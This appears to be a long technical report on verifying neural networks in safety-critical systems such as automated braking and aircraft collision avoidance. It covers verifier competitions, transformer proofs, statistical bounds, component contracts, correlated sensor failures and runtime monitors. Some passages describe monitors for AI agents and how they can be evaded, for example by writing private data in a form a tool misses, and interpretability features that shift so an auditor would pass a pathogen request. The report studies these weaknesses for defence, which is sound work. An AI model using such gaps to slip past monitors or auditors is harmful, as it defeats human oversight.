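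The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible advisories.

These inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write the specification as a formula. One rule is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The Reluplex researchers wrote ten such rules. Verifiers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

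At first, an answer took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. The answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The competition also added 50 questions about monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, all of which had counterexamples. A counterexample is also useful, because it gives engineers an exact situation in which the network breaks the rule.

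### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the 24 tasks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 139 | 47 | 0 |
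| Indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, small transformers | about 70,000 | Label survives one brightness step per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |

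A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but the winner proved every property on it. Difficulty depends more on the type of network and on how many neurons the chosen inputs could switch on or off. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only one pixel to change.

The task closest to the braking example uses a simplified version of YOLO, a popular object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of the boxes the detector draws still identifies the same object after any small change to the pixels. The winner proved this for 66 of 72 cases and left the other six unsettled. A vehicle's detector would be larger and work on much more detailed images.

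These rates don't measure the share of ordinary questions a verifier can settle, because for several tasks the organisers had removed questions that a simple method could already prove. For the transformers, they had also removed questions for which an attack found a counterexample.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to resist changes to images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 84% of the original photographs correctly, and provably kept the right label on 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained and tested for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. A proof about altered photographs would not justify using a detector that misses more pedestrians in ordinary ones.

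Verifiers can have bugs. The competition recorded one incorrect result from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, in second place, had none, although its developers had a coding agent write it in two months. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, far more than any other. The competition had little chance of catching a false proof among them, because the task's organisers had filtered out the known counterexamples. Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but chips round numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the network as it runs. A longer-term aim of the competition is for every tool to output a proof that a small separate program could check.

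### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks because of a step called attention. Attention computes how strongly each word should draw on every other word by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input, whereas a simpler network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights.

Products are hard to bound tightly with flat surfaces. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Then qk is at least 0 and at least q + k − 1, and it is at most q and at most k. When q and k are both 0.5, these bounds only place the product between 0 and 0.5, although it is exactly 0.25. A transformer adds up many such products, so the errors in the bounds accumulate.

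Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve these bounds by using a ReLU to combine the two lower surfaces, and likewise the two upper ones. Existing methods for ReLUs can then tighten the result. On ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, this gave more precise results for most of the 1,400 questions. Liu and colleagues still describe the verification of transformers as at "a very early stage". Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, address the next step, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to one. They prove that the worst case occurs when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, and that only a few of these combinations need checking. They tested this on small image models.

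The largest transformer results are for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about individual attention heads in its 124-million-parameter version. Earlier research had found that two heads in the first layer did the same job, tracking repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences while allowing small changes to the numbers that represent each word. They could prove that the first head kept its main target in all 60 sentences, but could prove this for the second in only one. The second head had picked the expected target in just 36 of the unchanged sentences. Checking single examples had not revealed most of this difference between the heads.

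The larger of these changes in the study are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the proofs do not cover replacing one word with another. For statements that span several layers, part of the error bound is estimated from samples and then enlarged by a safety factor. Such a bound is weaker than a proof over all inputs, although Zhang and colleagues call all their results sound. The method also ran on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, taking about 45 minutes per example.

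### No formula for a pedestrian

The main problem with verifying the camera detector is the lack of a formal specification, which faster verifiers would not solve. The detector should report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one. To prove that it does, a verifier needs a formula that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that formula, which is why engineers train a network for the job.

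They usually prove something narrower. They take a photograph that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the detector's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most work in the field had been on properties of this kind, and such properties still make up much of the competition.

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a proof that lets each colour value change by at most one level covers about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, but a person could not tell any of them from the original. If the pedestrian takes a single step, the new image is far outside that set.

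Proofs about camera movement have the same limitation. In the competition's indoor task, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels that far in less than a millionth of a second. If each proof covered a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, covering one metre of a vehicle's approach to one pedestrian in one street would take 50,000 proofs.

Such a proof also shows only that the answer doesn't change. If the person who labelled the photograph mistook a poster for a pedestrian, the proof extends that mistake to every nearby image. A useless detector that reports a pedestrian in every image would pass all these tests. Robustness proofs are still useful against someone who alters images on purpose, since they rule out every attack within the stated limit.

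Describing scenes instead of pixels can give a more meaningful set of inputs. In another competition task, one network draws a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over a small range of scenes. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. The specification refers to distance, which is what a driver cares about, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, and testing is needed to find out whether real roads look like them.

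### Bounding the failure rate by testing

Testing doesn't require a formula, since people can label photographs of pedestrians without being able to define a pedestrian. But it gives engineers a statistical bound instead of a proof.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, and we can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

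p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Miss rate to rule out | Scenes with a pedestrian, none missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A modest claim therefore needs little data. A contract that specifies a miss rate of at most 5% in dry daylight needs only 59 suitable scenes if the detector makes no mistakes. At one scene per second, three billion scenes would take 95 years. A fleet of a million vehicles that each met ten pedestrians a day could collect that many in 300 days, but someone would have to establish independently whether a pedestrian was present each time. A single miss raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

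The scenes must also be independent, so thirty frames of the same person count as roughly one test. The scenes must come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and scenes from a simulator support only a claim about performance in the simulator. Retraining the detector produces a new network, so the manufacturer can no longer rely on the old count.

A low average failure rate offers little protection against an attacker. If one image in a billion fools the detector, random testing will probably never find one, but someone searching for one might. A robustness proof covers even the worst input in a tiny set, while a statistical bound applies to typical inputs from a broad one.

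### Verifying a readable substitute

Another approach is to find a readable model that behaves like the network and verify that model instead. What this proves about the network depends on how closely the two agree.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to verify a neural network the size of GPT-2. Somani first looked for a small part of the model that could, by itself, choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. A part with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right, but the one error rules out a proof that it always chooses correctly. For the similar task of closing brackets, only a version with all 144 attention heads was right every time.

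To build a part that could be verified, Somani then replaced an attention head with a short program that selects words by their identity and position. He froze the rest of the model and trained only the weights that carry information into and out of the program. The final circuit has three connections. For all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, the software proved that the circuit chooses the right mark, ignores irrelevant content and tolerates small changes to the numbers just before the output. It also confirmed that each connection is necessary for some of the prompts. The whole check took 67 seconds.

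A computer can check the choice of quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts by trying each one. The proof adds a guarantee of tolerance to small changes, which covers infinitely many cases. It doesn't cover prompts outside the list, and Somani reports a counterexample among them. It also applies only to the rebuilt circuit, not to the original model. The original model got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right with the two relevant attention heads switched off, so it has another way to do the task that nobody has verified.

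Researchers more often leave the model unchanged and train a separate network to imitate one of its layers, using features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested these networks, which they call interpretable replacement networks, on five language models. They reworded sentences while trying to keep the meaning, then compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer, the least stable replacement kept roughly eight or nine of the 20 when one word became a synonym, and about two when a language model rephrased the sentence. The most stable kept about 16 with a synonym and 11 with a rephrased sentence. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen changed from "pathogen" to "workplace culture", so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

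Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. A faithful replacement should reflect such changes, so the fault is not always in the replacement. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement and the layer it imitates. Special training cut this proven bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive a change of wording. The bounds also apply to one layer at a time, and the sets of inputs they cover are still too small to combine into a guarantee for the whole model.

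A bound of this kind would make a substitute useful for the braking vehicle. Suppose a readable model gives a pedestrian score of at least 0.8 for every image in a set, and its score never differs from the detector's by more than 0.1. The detector's score must then be at least 0.7. But to prove the 0.1 limit, a verifier has to analyse the detector itself, which the engineers hoped to avoid. They can skip this step if they replace the detector with the readable model, but no readable model yet recognises pedestrians well enough. They can also skip it for networks small enough to compile exactly into a decision diagram, but a camera detector is far too large for that.

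## From verified parts to a guarantee for the whole system

Whether the vehicle stops depends on the camera detector, the radar, the braking rule, the brakes and the road, so a proof about the detector alone is not enough. Engineers can rarely verify all of these at once, so they verify the parts separately and then have to show that the results combine into a guarantee for the whole system.

### Contracts

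Engineers usually connect the parts with contracts. The table gives illustrative contracts for a vehicle that brakes when its camera reports a pedestrian.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Dry daylight | Reports at least 95% of pedestrians by the time they are 17 metres away |
| Braking rule | The camera has reported a pedestrian | Sends a brake command within 0.2 seconds |
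| Brakes | A brake command, a dry road and a speed of at most 50 km/h | Stop the vehicle within 13 metres |

Contracts form a chain when every assumption either matches another component's guarantee or becomes an assumption about the whole system. Here the detector's report triggers the braking rule, and the rule's command triggers the brakes. The vehicle travels almost 3 metres in 0.2 seconds and at most 13 more while braking, so it stops within 16 metres. In daylight and dry weather, on a dry road and at up to 50 km/h, it therefore stops in time for at least 95% of pedestrians. No component guarantees the weather, the road surface or the speed, so all three remain conditions of the result.

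Contracts may also spare engineers from verifying the whole system again when they update a learned component, provided the new version meets the same contract (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). But the components must also agree on what their messages mean. If the detector measures 17 metres from a camera mounted 2 metres behind the bumper, the vehicle has only 15 metres in which to stop. If another component takes the message to mean 17 metres of stopping room, the guarantee for the whole system fails even though every component meets its contract.

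Many published guarantees leave out assumptions about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of results for machines controlled by software, found that these assumptions appear less often in safety guarantees than in claims about performance or feasibility. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare in every kind of guarantee.

### Connecting a network's proof to the surrounding code

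*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues) works through a complete chain of proof for a small neural network that controls a car. The car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. The network receives the last two sensor readings of the car's position and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

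The network's contract limits a quantity we can call its deviation:

deviation = output + 2 × current reading − previous reading

Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the deviation must be less than 1.25 in either direction. To see why this is enough, we can substitute the contract into the equations of motion. The velocities cancel, leaving

next position = wind shift + deviation + previous sensor error − 2 × current sensor error

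The four terms add up to at most 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3 metres, which is exactly half the width of the road. Because the deviation is always below 1.25 metres, the car stays just inside the edge. Its next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the contract's assumption holds again and the argument can be repeated for any number of steps. But with a sensor error of 0.3 metres, the total could reach 3.15 metres and the proof would fail.

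The full proof has three parts:

1. Any controller that meets the contract keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a rescaled version of the contract makes such a controller.
3. This particular network meets the rescaled version.

The rescaling is needed because the network works with numbers between 0 and 1 instead of metres, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. Proof assistants handle the argument about the car well, but the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had only a few hundred neurons. Specialised verifiers can handle much larger networks but cannot reason about the surrounding program. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to join the two kinds of proof.

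Without a common language, engineers write the same contract separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and can only judge informally whether the versions agree. The Vehicle tool generates all three from one text that gives distances in metres and that a road engineer can read. This removes a source of error between the proofs, but someone still has to show that real winds and sensors stay within the limits stated in the contract.

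### Contracts that engineers can only test

A cross-wind controller has two numerical inputs, so a verifier can cover all their possible values. Nobody can do the same for a camera-based pedestrian detector, because no formula defines which images show a pedestrian.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses perception contracts, which separate what engineers can prove from what they can only test. For every true state of the world, the contract lists the outputs the perception network may give. When a car is really 20 metres ahead, for example, the contract might allow any estimate from 18 to 21 metres. The contract must meet two conditions. The first, correctness, is that the vehicle stays safe whichever allowed estimate it receives, and engineers can sometimes prove this. The second, conformance, is that the network's estimates always fall within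 the allowed range, and engineers check this only against data.

Miao and colleagues also use the idea in reverse while the vehicle is driving. For each estimate, their system works out which true states could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. They tested this in simulation on cruise controllers that follow another car, including in rain and fog. Of 45 scenarios that had led to a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. The 12 failures may have occurred because the true state was outside the range the system considered. That range came from a second neural network trained on data, so the method moves part of the trust to another learned component.

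A statistical bound can also replace the missing proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that uses data to bound a perception network's error, then calculates every state the vehicle could reach within a stated time if the error stays within that bound. The calculation of the vehicle's motion is exact, but the guarantee holds only with the same probability as the statistical bound.

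### Sensors that fail together

At a threshold of 0.03, the vehicle never brakes on a radar alarm alone, so the radar has been of little use so far. Suppose the engineers lower the threshold to 0.005. A radar alarm alone gives a probability of 0.009, so either sensor can now make the vehicle brake. The vehicle now brakes needlessly in about 7% of moments with an empty road, up from 2%, but it hits a pedestrian only if both sensors miss.

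The camera misses 5% of pedestrians and the radar 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of encounters. But fog may affect both sensors. The next table assumes fog in 10% of encounters.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10% | 32% | 55% | 17.6% |
| No fog | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| All encounters | 100% | 5% | 10% | 1.85% |

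Each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged, yet the vehicle fails nearly four times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Real radar usually copes with fog better than this, but the arithmetic is the same for anything that impairs both sensors. The two overall rates alone don't rule out an even worse result. The joint miss rate can't exceed the better sensor's miss rate, so it is at most 5%, which it would reach if the radar missed every pedestrian that the camera missed. Without information about dependence, the radar therefore adds nothing to the guarantee.

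A Bayesian network can represent the problem with a fog variable that has arrows to both sensors' reports. This corrects the estimate but does not improve either sensor. The network also shows that fog causes about 95% of the joint misses. If the manufacturer prevents the vehicle from driving itself in fog, the failure rate falls to 0.1%.

Weather can also create a dependency between a sensor and a part that isn't a sensor. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which uses Bayesian networks to model such dependencies, gives the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road more slippery. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h normally detects a pedestrian at 40 metres and needs 12 metres to stop. It can still stop in time if rain only halves the detection distance to 20 metres or only doubles the stopping distance to 24 metres,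 but not if rain does both.

Other shared causes are harder to notice. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. That assumption can fail when a software fault freezes or delays the data before the system combines the readings, or when the sensors are out of alignment. A misaligned sensor can show no sign of a fault and still place a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

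### Testing redundant networks

Engineers would need far less testing if a system's detectors failed independently. To show directly that a system misses fewer than one pedestrian in a billion, they need about three billion scenes without a miss. If the system missed a pedestrian only when two independent detectors both did, each detector would need a miss rate of only about one in 32,000. Around 120,000 scenes without a miss for each detector would then give 95% confidence in the pair.

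In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic tested whether neural networks are independent enough for this. They trained image classifiers on standard academic data sets, varying the training data, network design and initial weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, where 1 means that they always fail together. If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians, a correlation of 0.6 means that both miss the same pedestrian 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

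Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to reduce testing as much as expected. The experiments were small and are five years old, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to a modern camera and radar. But they show that separate training alone is poor evidence of independence, so engineers have to measure joint failures, which takes much more data than measuring each detector separately.

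### Bounds that do not assume independence

Software agents have the same problem when several unreliable tools handle a task. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that, before an agent acts, calculates the worst-case probability of breaking a security rule.

In the paper's example, an agent removes private data from one file, combines the result with a second file and prepares to send everything to an outside company. The first file contains private data with probability 0.9, the removal tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file contains private data with probability 0.2.

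| Step | If all events are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Private data survives in the first file | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| The combined file contains private data | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only on files that contain private data, and the two sources of private data never overlap. If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, the agent can send the file under the calculation that assumes independence but not under the worst-case calculation.

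The difference can be much larger. If a tool with a 10% failure rate runs twice on the same file, the risk may still be 10%, rather than the 1% found by multiplying the two rates. A tool that overlooks an unusual format for phone numbers the first time will overlook it again.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of facts, which doubles in number with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that tracks only pairs of facts, and they prove that it can overestimate the worst-case risk but never underestimate it. On short command-line tasks with a risk limit of 20%, the monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk was over the limit and no others. A method that assumed the facts were independent let 40% of those actions through. Because the researchers chose the tools' failure rates at random and used the exact worst case as the right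 answer, the experiment shows how close the estimate comes to the exact worst case. It doesn't measure how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

The guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot change the tools' failure rates, for example by writing private data in a form that a tool is known to miss. On long tasks, the bound can approach 100% even when each risk is small, and the monitor would then block almost everything.

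### Errors that build up over time

The same drift affects a world model that predicts many steps ahead. Suppose each predicted step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run of n steps is entirely correct is 0.999ⁿ, which is 99% after 10 steps, 90% after 100 and about 37% after 1,000. Without an assumption about how the errors are related, the chance for 1,000 steps could be anywhere from zero to 99.9%. It is zero if each step fails in a different 0.1% of runs, because every run then contains an error, and 99.9% if all the steps fail in the same runs.

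A guarantee for the next two seconds can therefore be much stronger than one for a whole journey. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h stops in under two seconds. At ten predictions a second, it makes about 20 predictions in that time, and the chance that all of them are correct is 98%. The vehicle can then measure its surroundings again instead of building on old predictions.

Another remedy is to prove that every step leaves the system in a safe state, as the proof about the cross-wind does. No error accumulates as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But if the sensor exceeds its error limit in 0.1% of steps, the chance that the assumptions hold for 1,000 steps is again about 37%. If they fail, the car might still stay on the road, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

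### Runtime monitors and a simple backup

Engineers can also accept that a neural network will sometimes fail, and design the system to limit the damage while it is running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design in which a monitor switches from an unverified high-performance controller to a simple safe controller when necessary. In a vehicle, the safe controller might only brake.

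*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) applies this design to obstacle detection. The main system uses neural networks, while a separate safety layer runs a conventional algorithm on data from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Earlier work showed that this algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. The minimum height therefore increases with distance. Faster vehicles need to detect obstacles from further away, so the formula also sets a maximum safe speed.

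In the earlier version of this design, the vehicle made a full emergency stop whenever the safety layer found a dangerous obstacle that the neural networks had missed. This could cause many needless stops. In the new version, the safety layer first sends the main system the limits that its planned action would break, so that it can propose another action, such as steering around the obstacle. The vehicle makes the emergency stop only if the new proposal also fails the check.

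Bansal and colleagues prove that every action the vehicle takes is safe if the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe fallback is always available, and the safety layer is operating within its stated limits. The proof does not depend on the quality of the neural networks. However, the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will move next, so a pedestrian who suddenly steps off the pavement may leave no safe action available.

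The new design also lets the safety layer use lane markings detected by a neural network. Bansal and colleagues count lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, although both may read the same sensor. An error in one therefore can't pass directly to the other, but a frozen image could still cause errors in both.

A backup is most valuable if it is simple enough that it might never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, study a complex component A paired with a very simple component B, either of which can bring the system to safety. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, restate the main result:

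P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect components is wrong because the same situations may be difficult for both. Engineers can instead multiply the main component's failure rate by the probability that the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup works even in difficult situations. If the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no faults, the chance that both miss a pedestrian is at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. The radar cannot be this backup because engineers already know that it misses 10% of pedestrians. A lidar algorithm might qualify, within the heights, distances and weather that its proof covers.

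The backup also needs to sense the road independently. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which the system's symbolic description of the scene omits a pedestrian. All later reasoning follows correctly from that description, but the description is wrong, and a monitor that reads only the description will not detect the error.

### What "mostly verified" can mean

The measures of neural share differ widely for the braking system when an alarm from either sensor is enough to make it brake.

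| Measure | Neural share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 99.99% | Millions of weights and five table entries |
| Decisions, all moments | 94% | A different camera report would change the decision whenever the radar is silent |
| Decisions, moments with a pedestrian | 10% | The radar is silent in only 10% of these moments |
| Risk | 100% | A perfect detector would prevent every joint miss |

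A perfect radar would prevent every joint miss, so its share of the risk is also 100%. When a failure needs two errors, shares of risk can add up to more than 100%. They measure how much engineers could gain by improving each component, not how much each component is to blame.

A verified share has the same ambiguity. Suppose a vehicle's software has 100,000 lines, of which engineers have proved 99,000 correct.

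| Part | Lines | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 99,000 | 0 |
| Display and logging, unverified | 900 | 2 |
| Code that reads the camera's messages, unverified | 100 | 8 |

The system is 99% verified by size, but all the risk comes from the other 1%. Proving the display and logging code correct would raise the verified share to 99.9% but remove only a fifth of the risk. Proving the remaining 100 unverified lines correct instead would raise it to 99.1% and remove four fifths. Counting the situations covered can be misleading in the same way. A guarantee for every encounter without fog would cover 90% of encounters but only 5% of the joint misses.

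Something similar happened with a real file-compression program. AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the program with more than 105 million test inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is a strong result for this kind of software. It found two bugs elsewhere, one in the unverified code that reads archive files and the other in the software that runs every Lean program. A file of 156 bytes could trigger either one.

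Specifications and the code around a checker can also contain errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which reports on AI agents building verified checkers, notes that reviewers found defects in specifications, including published standards. It also warns that a verified checker is useless if the code that prints its verdict prints the wrong one.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calculates the risk from sudden hazards by multiplying how often a situation arises by the probabilities of a wrong response, a collision and an injury. Engineers can then set a risk limit for the whole vehicle and work out how reliable its response must be. They can count lines of code or parameters exactly, but to estimate these probabilities they need years of driving data and a model of how failures depend on each other.

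### Submodels that handle most of the "yes" decisions

Brassart and Simon, in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, measure the share of a system's decisions that can be formally analysed. They report that their method reaches over 94% on some benchmarks without losing accuracy. Their system combines one large neural network with one or more small ones and outputs "yes" if any of them does. If a small network outputs "yes" and engineers can convert that network into a decision diagram, they can use the diagram to explain the decision and check its properties.

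The small networks have to be very small. Brassart and Simon timed the conversion for networks with ten neurons in a single hidden layer.

| Yes-or-no inputs | Average time to convert |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.018 seconds |
| 10 | 0.18 seconds |
| 15 | 3.5 seconds |
| 20 | 103 seconds |
| 25 | 2,693 seconds, or about 45 minutes |

Beyond 15 inputs, the conversion time roughly doubles with each added input. The four data sets in the main experiment have between 16 and 113 yes-or-no inputs. At that rate, converting a network of this size would take about 12 hours with 29 inputs and far longer than the age of the universe with 113. Brassart and Simon do not report conversion times for the networks they trained, so the experiment measures how many decisions small networks can take over, but not whether engineers can convert all of those networks in practice.

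The 94% figure comes from a single small network on Adult, a data set about people's incomes. On Compas, a data set about reoffending, the figure was 75%. Among the positive cases that the whole system correctly accepted, these are the shares that the small network also accepted. They exclude all rejections, because the system rejects a case only when the large network does too.

The preliminary test on diabetes data, which used three small networks, shows what this means for all decisions. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, about half of the test cases were positive, so we can work out the outcomes for 1,000 people.

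| System's decision | 500 positive cases | 500 negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| A small network says yes | 360 | 135 |
| Only the large network says yes | 45 | 40 |
| All say no | 95 | 325 |

The small networks accepted 360 of the 405 positive cases that the system accepted, so their coverage by this measure is 89%. But they decided only 495 of the 1,000 cases, about half. They also wrongly accepted 135 of the 500 negative cases (27%). The large network cannot overrule these acceptances, so most of the system's false alarms come from the small networks, which engineers can analyse.

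A model can be analysable and still be wrong. A decision diagram lets engineers find exactly which inputs lead to a yes, but it also reproduces the small network's mistakes. To prove the diagram correct, they would need a specification of who has diabetes, and nobody can write one using only the eight measurements in the data.

Increasing coverage can even lead to more errors. In the main experiment, Brassart and Simon compared one small network with three, training the small networks before the large one. Using three small networks raised coverage on all four data sets, but on three of those sets they also wrongly accepted more negative cases. For Compas, coverage rose from 75% to 87% and wrong acceptances from 28% to 36%. The system with three small networks also had an F1 score 0.01 to 0.04 below the better of two conventional methods.

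Some guarantees carry over from a small network to the whole system. If the vehicle brakes whenever any of its networks outputs a brake command, a proof that one small network always outputs that command in a certain situation also proves that the vehicle will brake in that situation. But proving that the small network never outputs the command on an empty road does not prove that the vehicle won't brake there, because the large network can still make it brake.

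## How verification of the neural parts could be required

To require verification of the neural parts of the braking vehicle, a regulator would need a rule that an assessor could apply. The rule could limit how much of the system is neural, prescribe evidence for each neural component, set a risk target for the whole vehicle, or require a checker or monitor around the network. A developer could comply with any of these rules and still sell an unsafe vehicle.

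| Requirement | What an assessor would inspect | How a developer could comply and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the neural share | A count of parameters or decisions, or an estimate of risk | Enlarge or worsen the rest of the system |
| Evidence for each neural role | Tests, proofs and reviews of each component | Test many versions and submit the one that passes |
| Risk target for the whole system | The safety case and its assumptions | Choose convenient assumptions or easy roads |
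| Checker or monitor | The checker, its specification, its sensors and the fallback | Write a specification so weak that almost anything meets it |

### A cap on the neural share

A cap on the neural share of a system is simple to write, but it has to specify how that share is measured, and developers can manipulate all the obvious measures. Suppose a law allowed at most half of a system's parameters to be neural, and the camera detector has 4 million weights. The developer could add one yes-or-no variable with 22 yes-or-no parents to the Bayesian network. Its table would hold 2²² (about 4.2 million) numbers and bring the neural share down to 49%, even if the variable had no effect on braking.

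A cap on the share of decisions the camera can change could make the vehicle worse. If the vehicle brakes when either sensor raises an alarm, the camera can change the decision only when the radar raises no alarm, which is 94% of the time. A radar that raised false alarms half the time would cut this to about 50%, but the vehicle would then brake needlessly about half the time on an empty road.

A cap on the neural share of risk has a similar flaw. If the detector causes 8 dangerous failures per million hours and the rest of the vehicle causes 2, the neural share is 80%. If worse brakes raised the failures from the rest of the vehicle to 8, the neural share would fall to 50%, but the total would rise from 10 failures per million hours to 16.

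Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which requires no such number. This rule would permit the neural detector, because no readable model recognises pedestrians as well, but it could rule out a neural network for the braking decision.

### Evidence for each neural role

A rule could instead require evidence suited to what each network does. The camera detector would need a statistical bound on its miss rate, estimated from labelled scenes in stated conditions. If a network only makes proposals that an exact procedure weighs, the assessor would examine that procedure and test whether the proposals include pedestrians often enough. A network that replaces inference would, like the detector, need a measured error rate.

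If a language model wrote the tables at the factory, the assessor could review the tables and ignore the language model. The EU's aviation safety agency takes a similar approach to AI tools in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If safety work relies on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. Full verification is demanding, because thoroughly reviewing a large network can take longer than building it by hand.

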